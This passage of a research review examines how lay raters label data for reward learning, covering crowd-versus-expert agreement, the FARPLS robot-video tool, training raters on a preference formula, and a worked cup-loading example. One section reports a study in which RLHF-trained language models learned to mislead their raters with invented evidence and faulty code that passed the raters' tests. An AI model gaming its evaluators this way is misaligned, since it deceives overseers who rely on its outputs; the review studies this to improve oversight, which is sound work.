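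For each text, the researchers calculated the chance that two answers drawn at random would differ, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of workers who answered "yes". This chance was 14 percentage points higher on the hard texts than on the easy ones, and 10 points higher on texts that had divided the PhD students than on texts that hadn't. Some of the crowd's disagreement therefore came from ambiguous texts or instructions, which were also hard for better-trained people. But the crowd agreed with the PhD students less than the students agreed with each other, whether or not the students were consistent on the task. Recent language models came much closer to the students.

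Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They had written the new rules themselves, so agreement might improve less among other raters.

### One visible feature or a whole judgment

Narrower questions may partly explain why laypeople do better with images, but Kumar and colleagues' results suggest they are not the whole explanation, because the crowd also did poorly on narrow questions about text. Whether a reply contains practical advice is plain from the words, and pairs of experts agreed on it with kappas of 0.69 to 0.81, but the crowd's kappa with the experts was only 0.34. For whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, the crowd's kappa was 0.43. Both are higher than the 0.20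 for whether the person would feel understood, so asking about a visible feature seems to help, but the crowd remained far behind the experts.

Laypeople could do well with images even when no single feature decided the answer. To classify a skin lesion, they had to weigh its whole appearance and choose among seven types. But the crowd mislabelled half of the clips showing separate B-lines, which are a visible feature with a written definition.

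### A known answer to learn from

In the lung study, users' average accuracy rose to 80–81% after about 75 test clips, with teaching clips in between, while the specialists' accuracy stayed about the same. The users seem to have learned, though some of the rise may have come from weaker users giving up. In the skin study, people who labelled more images were also more accurate.

None of the text studies gave raters hundreds of corrected answers, though one group in Kumar and colleagues' study had an hour of training. Those workers answered three of the 21 questions, and their median kappa with the experts was 0.51, compared with 0.26 on the 18 questions answered by other workers. On one question, about warmth and concern in the reply, they reached 0.70, higher than the agreement between any pair of experts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training doesn't close the gap, because these workers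 still fell short of the experts on easier questions. Training may still narrow it, although the trained workers rated different conversations on a shorter scale, which could also explain their higher agreement.

Giving raters feedback also requires knowing the correct answer. A biopsy can show whether a lesion is a melanoma, but no comparable test can show whether a reply is empathic. Correcting raters against an expert panel would teach them the panel's view of empathy, which would be useful only if the developer wants that view.

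### Who the crowd was

The lung study discarded about two-thirds of all answers, but this filter may not explain the crowd's success. In the skin study, a simple vote that included everyone scored 78.2%, and the best combination of selecting and weighting voters reached only 80.5%.

However, these studies drew heavily on people with medical training or experience. In the skin study, 56.5% of participants were medical students and only 10.3% said they had no medical experience, although most had never worked in dermatology. In the lung study, people with medical experience gave 64.7% of the answers that counted. In the bowel study, only 3% of those who outlined the training frames said they were doctors, but most of the platform's active users were health science students. The studies therefore show that people outside the specialty can label images well after practice. They provide much less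 evidence about people with no medical background, and Duggan and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

Selecting workers wouldn't have helped much with the empathy ratings if most of them had a broader idea than the experts of what counts as empathy. Kumar and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since averaging the crowd's ratings didn't make them agree with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

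### Fluent style in place of correctness

A rater who can't check a text's content has to judge it mostly by its style, and a text can read well but be wrong. In Freitag and colleagues' error marks, the best machine translation from Chinese had 1.60 more error points per segment than the best human translation. Accuracy errors, such as a changed or missing meaning, accounted for 1.19 of those points and fluency errors for 0.40. Readers can notice awkward English without help, but they usually have to compare the translation with the original to find a changed meaning.

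The medical answers fit this explanation in part. For ChatGPT and Gemini, laypeople trusted answers more when physicians found them more logically consistent, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.45. Trust rose with medical accuracy only for Gemini (0.47); the correlation was 0.03 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for Claude. Laypeople also found ChatGPT's more accurate answers harder to understand. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each correlation uses only 30 answers and Claude's answers show no link between trust and logical consistency.

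Specialists also respond to presentation. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians asked their own medical questions and chose between answers from two language models. They gave reasons for 153 of their choices, citing depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in about a fifth. The preferred answers were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. But when the researchers adjusted for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations, the models' ratings correlated at 0.96 with the unadjusted ones. Style evidently influenced some choices but did not decide which models did well overall. Clinicians may also have mentioned detail because both answers were accurate and they needed another reason to choose.

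### Training against raters who cannot check

A system trained on ratings can learn to exploit the raters' mistakes, as with the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models also learn to do this when nobody intends it.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers trained each model by reinforcement learning, then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after, without telling them which were which. For reading, they hired 35 people with experience in reading and answering questions and gave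 them three minutes per question. For programming, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and the other with a general reward model fitted to votes on a public website that compares chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model for those. To imitate the students, who typically wrote two or three simple tests, they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for the problem.

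| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all, but people approved their outputs more often. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there can't be due to a change in which questions it missed.

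After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. The programming model's code was harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

These were small models, and the programming reward was deliberately as weak as the students' own checks. The raters had the relevant skill, programming for the students and reading for the others, but too little time to check everything. Wen and colleagues didn't test lay raters who have plenty of time but lack the knowledge to judge a medical answer. Such raters are just as dependent on how convincing the answer sounds. The method of checking also matters. The reading model's task-specific reward came from people who had judged the arguments without a time limit, and training on it still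 made wrong answers more convincing.

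## Tests of dividing the task and helping the rater

More time doesn't help raters who can't see what they are judging or don't know which details matter. A project can also change what it shows raters, teaches them or asks them. FARPLS, the labelling tool for videos of a robot arm moving cans to a bin, mainly changes what they see.

### What labellers miss in robot videos

Lyu and colleagues began by studying how people label without help. Twelve people aged 19 to 28, mostly unfamiliar with robotics, compared 36 pairs of clips in a plain interface that showed each pair side by side. They then watched a recording of their screen, recalled what they had been thinking, and answered questions about it.

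Many participants worked out what they cared about only as they went along. One decided early that the robot must not knock a can over, because he thought it probably couldn't pick up a fallen one. Then he saw it knock a can down and still grab it, so he changed the priority he gave to collisions. Others couldn't say whether a path was long because they didn't know how long the robot's paths usually were.

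Participants also overlooked details, and one missed a can bumping the table. Another couldn't judge power use without knowing which joints use the most. Participants said they would consider contact force and power use if someone told them the figures, since neither is visible in the videos. Boredom made these problems worse, and one participant called the work "incredibly tedious".

### Charts, key moments and the order of pairs

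FARPLS calculates 11 features of each clip, including collisions, path length, smoothness and the greatest force the hand exerts. Buttons beside the videos jump to key moments, such as a collision or the release of the can, and loop them from the camera angle that shows them best. For each clip, a chart shows the feature that is the most standard deviations from the average and marks where both clips fall.

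The software also chooses the order of the pairs. It groups similar clips and starts with pairs from groups the labeller hasn't seen, so that labellers learn the range of the robot's behaviour early. After every ten or so pairs, it repeats an earlier one. It then praises the care of labellers who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who change it.

Some of the figures measure less than their names suggest. The figure for power use, for example, adds up how far the joints rotate but leaves out the load on them. An arm holding a heavy can motionless at full stretch draws power and strains its shoulder, but the figure doesn't rise. None of the 11 features is joint torque, so even a labeller who studied every chart could prefer a smooth sweep that strains a joint.

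### The comparison with a plain interface

Lyu and colleagues then recruited 42 new people. Half used FARPLS and the other half used a plain interface. Each person labelled 105 different pairs, plus 10 repeats they were not told about.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds | 0.002 |
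| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| Boredom, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 | 0.04 |

If we ignore ties and assume that slips are independent, 79% consistency means that labellers depart from their own usual answer about 12% of the time, and 89% means about 6%. On those assumptions, FARPLS halved the slips. The work took 39% more time but did not feel harder.

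Some of this gain may come from how the researchers measured it. The messages in FARPLS rewarded people for repeating their answers, which is what the consistency score measures, and the plain interface had no such messages. The software also drew each repeat at random from the pairs labelled so far, so early pairs came up most often. On average, about 3.5 of the 10 repeats would come from a person's first 15 pairs. FARPLS had chosen some of those early pairs to show distinct kinds of behaviour, and clear differences are easier to judge consistently. Lyu and colleagues didn't test the charts, the ordering and the messages separately.

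### Whether consistent labels are correct

FARPLS may produce better labels. Of the 21 people who used the plain interface, 18 overlooked power use and 14 overlooked contact force. Labellers can't consider a force they don't know about, so telling them about it removes one cause of error.

But labellers can also become more consistent by following the same misleading cue. For example, a robot arm may take an unusually long path because it folds its elbow to reduce strain on a joint. If the chart highlights path length, a labeller who rejects the long path every time will look very consistent.

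Lyu and colleagues had too few labels to train and test a reward model, and they had no reference labels, so their experiment can't show whether correctness improved. One way to find out would be to compare both groups' labels with those of engineers who had torque logs. Asking the labellers wouldn't be enough, because the two groups gave nearly the same answer (4.00 and 3.90 out of 7) when asked whether they might have overlooked important details, although one group had received far more information.

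### Teaching raters the formula

Even well-informed raters may not choose according to the formula on which the reward model is based. Researchers usually look for a formula that describes people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to make people's choices fit the existing formula.

Their participants judged clips of a van driving on a grid. The van loses a point for most moves, gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers taught everyone these values. They then tried to steer some people towards judging clips by the "score so far", which is the return within the clip, and others towards the "biggest possible final score", which assumes perfect driving afterwards. When two clips start in the same place and nothing depends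 on chance, the second rule ranks them the same way as the regret-based formula.

The rules can rank the same two clips differently. Suppose the van starts at least three steps from its destination and each clip lasts three moves. In one clip, the van picks up a coin while driving three steps away from the destination, and scores −2. In the other, it drives three steps closer and scores −3. The coin clip has the higher score so far, but it leaves the van with six more steps to drive. If each step subtracts a point, the coin clip's highest possible final score is five points lower.

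The researchers tried showing people the relevant score beside each clip, training them to calculate it, and rewording the question. Training included explanations and 12 practice pairs with feedback. This table shows how often people's choices matched each rule, without and with help:

| Change | Matches score so far | Matches biggest final score |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 48.6%, 75.3% | 55.9%, 75.8% |
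| Training | 53.7%, 75.5% | 68.8%, 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 60.0%, 86.3% | 72.9%, 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8%, 65.2% | 69.9%, 68.7% |

Showing raters the score works only if the developer already knows the reward, which is what asking people is meant to find out. Training had a large effect, but the trained groups also answered a more explicit question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the question. For the second game, people trained on the final score reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained on the score so far. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a harder calculation and then a new game tired them out.

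The rewording test used "Which path do you prefer?" as its neutral question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards judging by the score so far. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no clear difference, perhaps because people already tended to judge that way. In a later test, which added tunnels that sent the van to random places, a question meant to steer people towards one rule significantly shifted them towards another, so a project should test a new wording before relying on it.

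The number of labels makes these effects look more certain than they are. Apart from the test that displayed scores, each group contained only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treated their labels as separate observations. The researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the game or preferred a clip that ended in disaster, which removed 33 of the 60 recruits in the first rewording experiment.

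A better fit to the formula doesn't guarantee a better reward either. People trained on the score so far gave labels that fitted their formula much better than the untrained group's did, but the rewards learned from those labels performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the formula, which can leave the reward undetermined. Adding the same number of points to every step doesn't change how clips of equal length compare, but an agent that earns points at every step may prefer to keep driving forever. Training people on the final score led to better learned rewards, although it changed their labels less.

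### Whose judgment the labels express

Such training may replace the rater's values with the designer's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their training changes only how people use their goals to answer, not the goals themselves. Their experiments can't fully test this claim, because they also told participants what every event in the game was worth.

The participants' own opinions partly support the objection. After training, the researchers asked them how often they agreed that the path with the higher taught score was always better, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 among people taught the final score but only 4.2 among those taught the score so far. Many people in the second group had apparently learned to give answers they didn't fully endorse.

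A person can correctly report which path has the higher score so far and still prefer the other one. This needn't be a problem as long as nobody treats the report as the person's overall preference. That risk is greater when raters are taught a rule about what matters. The worked examples and filter that brought Uni-RLHF's crowd workers to 98% agreement, for instance, taught them to apply the researchers' ranking of safety and speed, whatever they would have chosen themselves.

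### One kind of cell at a time

Teaching a whole skill may be impractical, so some projects reduce what each rater has to know. In *Task design for crowdsourced glioma cell annotation in microscopy images*, Schwarze, Schaadt and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to label cells in images of brain tumours. This is hard because astrocytes, a normal type of brain cell, can change near a tumour until they look very much like tumour cells. Pathologists use stains, cell shape and knowledge of the surrounding tissue to tell them apart.

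The researchers developed the task through four pilot tests with 88 people. They gave each worker only one type of cell to find and reduced the image to three coloured stains. They left out a stain that specialists use to recognise the tumour cells, because another colour would have made the image harder to read. They wrote the instructions as simple visual rules, such as looking for a red nucleus with a blue, mostly star-shaped area around it. Workers had to pass a short practical test before starting.

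In one pilot, 18 volunteers labelled the same images in small and large tiles. Their majority labels had an F1 score of 0.78 with small tiles and 0.70 with large ones. F1 is calculated as it was for the bowel outlines, but using counts of cells instead of areas. The other pilots mostly led to changes based on feedback and observed mistakes, so we can't tell how much each change helped.

Small tiles caused a different problem for astrocytes, which are often sparse. The website required at least one mark per tile, so a rater shown an empty tile would have to mark something incorrectly. Schwarze and colleagues therefore used larger tiles for that task. An option to mark nothing would have removed the pressure to guess.

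In the final project, 712 workers labelled 235 images at about $10 per image, compared with an estimated $120 for a pathologist. Among the crowd's majority marks, 90% of those for astrocytes and 97% of those for tumour cells matched the expert labels used to check them. But the crowd found fewer than half the cells of either type, so its F1 score was about 0.63. Three experts agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.46), so the crowd was unlikely to match any one expert perfectly.

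Raters who followed the simplified rules could also make the same mistake. Neurons and cells in blood vessels can have the same red nuclei as astrocytes, and participants in the pilots marked them as astrocytes. The researchers added a picture guide showing the differences in shape, but workers still confused some of these cells in the final project. Only 62% of the crowd's astrocyte marks were correct on the expert-labelled tiles scattered through the task.

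### Guidelines for medical text

Written rules can replace some specialist knowledge when the evidence is in the text. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired ten professional annotators for seven labelling tasks, two of them medical. None of the annotators had a medical degree; their backgrounds included law, computing and business. In one medical task they assessed short texts about diseases for privacy, and in the other they identified 22 kinds of medical term.

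All ten annotators first labelled about 50 examples per task and sent questions about unclear rules. The researchers gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then labelled each item independently. The project cost $4,078 for 52,500 sets of labels, or about eight cents per set.

Agreement varied between the two medical tasks. Annotators' labels for medical terms had an F1 score of 0.82 when compared with each other. For privacy, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.39, and the annotators split three to two on about a fifth of the texts. Ke and colleagues see such splits as evidence of real borderline cases. This seems plausible because the annotators had already been through a round of clarification, but they may still have read the rules differently.

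They say trained general annotators can do both tasks accurately because the answers depend on explicit patterns and definitions. However, they report no comparison with medical specialists, so their figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. The tasks are also narrow. A guideline can help someone recognise a drug's name, but deciding whether the drug suits a patient takes much more knowledge.

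### Naming the feature that needs attention

A system can also direct people's attention to what it needs to learn. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method for a robot that learns from human demonstrations to carry a cup across a table. Suppose that in every demonstration the cup stays almost upright, but its distance from a laptop varies widely. Either the person doesn't care about the laptop or they were too busy controlling the cup to think about it, and the demonstrations alone don't show which.

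The software compares each feature's variation in the demonstrations with its variation in simulations where an agent either tries to control the feature or ignores it. If a feature seems neglected, the robot asks for more demonstrations with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then gives the new demonstrations more weight as evidence about that feature.

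Merker and colleagues tested these requests with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after the robot named the feature that was unclear. The researchers measured how well the learned reward selected good trajectories, on a scale normalised by the range of true rewards. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when people watched the robot. The differences are small but statistically clear.

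People therefore didn't learn what needed correcting from watching the robot, but a one-sentence request did help. Participants already knew all four goals and had heard them again before each condition, so the request directed their attention rather than giving them new information. Part of the benefit also comes from the weighting, which makes sense only when the software has information on which feature people were attending to.

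The requests in this study always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. In simulations where the software had to find the neglected feature, its requests generally led to better rewards than requests about random features. But the software can choose only from a list of candidate features. Participants were giving demonstrations, so the study does not show that the same requests would improve ratings.

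### Illustrative example: loading cups into a rack

These methods can be combined. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. A developer has 1,000 pairs of clips of a robot loading cups into a rack while people stand nearby. The usual question would be "which is better?" The developer replaces it with five others:

| Question | Who answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cup end upright? | Lay raters | A close-up of the rack |
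| Which motion came nearer to a person? | Lay raters | Rings drawn on the floor around the person, 25 cm apart |
| Was the force safe? | Software | The force sensor's log and a fixed limit |
| Does the posture wear the joint? | An engineer | The clip, joint angles and torques |
| Which trade-off between speed and caution is wanted? | Users | A plain statement of the facts |

The question about the cup has a yes-or-no answer. Surgeons agreed much better on questions of that kind than on overall skill scores.

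To combine the answers, the developer first rejects any clip in which the cup doesn't end upright or the force exceeds the limit. Suppose that in 310 of 1,000 pairs, exactly one clip fails. The developer has decided that the other clip then wins regardless of joint wear. Both clips fail in 40 pairs, which the developer leaves out, and both pass in the remaining 650.

Instead of reviewing all 650, the engineer can list suspect postures, such as a nearly straight elbow under load, and have software search the joint logs for them. Suppose the software finds one in 130 pairs. The engineer reviews those and a random 50 of the other 520, in case the list is incomplete. At two minutes each, these 180 pairs take 6 hours, compared with about 33 for all 1,000. If the engineer finds no wear in the 50 random pairs, the developer can be 95% confident that wear affects fewer than about 6% of the unflagged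 pairs, or roughly 30.

Users decide how much the remaining differences matter. The developer tells them, for instance, that one motion takes three seconds longer but stays 50 cm further from people, or that a certain posture means replacing a joint sooner. Suppose their choices show that they would wait two seconds to avoid crossing each ring and six seconds to avoid joint wear. Each passing clip then gets the score

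score = −seconds − 2 × rings crossed − 6 × wear

where wear is 1 if the engineer finds it and 0 otherwise. If clip A takes 6 seconds and crosses two rings, it scores −10. If clip B takes 9 seconds and crosses none, it scores −9 and wins. If the engineer then finds that clip B wears a joint, its score drops to −15 and clip A wins, although the lay raters' answers haven't changed. If another group of users cares more about speed, the developer can change the weights without asking anyone to watch the clips again.

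### Planting a clip with a known answer

The lay raters may still make the same mistake as one another. To check for this, the developer mixes in clips whose correct answers are known from another source. In one clip, the cup leans against its neighbour but looks upright from the front, and a tilt sensor has recorded the lean.

Suppose 27 of 30 raters say this cup is upright, but the sensor's reading shows that they are wrong. Two raters chosen at random would still agree 81% of the time, so their agreement would look respectable. A filter that removed people who disagreed with the majority would remove the three who were right.

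Medical labelling projects use known answers mainly to select good raters, but selection wouldn't help much here because nearly everyone made the same mistake. The developer should add a side view and ask raters again about every clip in which a cup stands next to another. If they still give the wrong answer, the developer should use the tilt sensor's reading instead.

Planted clips chosen at random would not reliably reveal rare problems. If leaning cups appear in 2% of clips, a random sample of 40 has only a 55% chance of containing one, and raising that to 95% takes about 150 clips. It also helps to plant clips likely to mislead raters, such as those with transparent cups, or with a robot hand so high above the floor that it seems to be over the wrong ring.

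### What the separate questions leave out

The score is a sum of penalties, so it leaves out interactions between them. Suppose two motions both cross two rings, but one takes 6 seconds and the other 9. The faster one scores −10 and the slower one −13. Users might well prefer the slower one, because a hand moving fast close to a person is more alarming than one moving slowly. Anyone judging the whole clip could take this into account. The developer could ask users about speed and distance together, but five features form ten pairs, and some interactions involve three or more features.

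Dividing the work can also remove context. Schwarze and colleagues observe that most pathologists prefer larger tiles because the surrounding tissue helps them interpret a cell. The lay workers in their study did better with small tiles, apparently because they made little use of the surroundings. Dividing a task in a way that helps laypeople may therefore make it harder for specialists.

Ke and colleagues found a similar drawback when they divided labelling among language models. One model split each task among others, and the system combined their answers. Average accuracy on three tasks was 64.8%, compared with 66.7% for a single model that reasoned through the whole task, and the divided version cost nearly five times as much. The researchers suggest that each model saw too little of the guidelines to resolve difficult cases. People may cope better with partial information, but in human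 labelling, too, the rules for one question can depend on another.

Every additional question also gives the rater another chance to make a mistake. If each of five answers is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right for only 77% of pairs. Many of these errors won't change which clip wins, but an error about whether a cup is upright can decide the comparison.

The most serious loss may be information about faults that nobody listed. The robot might drip dirty water onto clean cups or leave a cup where it keeps the dishwasher door from closing. None of the five questions covers these faults, so training a policy on the answers would not discourage them. The developer can't expect to write a complete list in advance, because the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed were still discovering what mattered while they labelled.

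The developer can recover some of what is lost by adding an open question, "Did anything else look wrong?", and by asking informed users to compare a sample of whole clips. If the users' overall choice contradicts the score, the developer can ask why and add a question or change the formula. These checks will catch the dripping water, but they will miss an invisible vibration that slowly loosens a screw unless a sensor records it.
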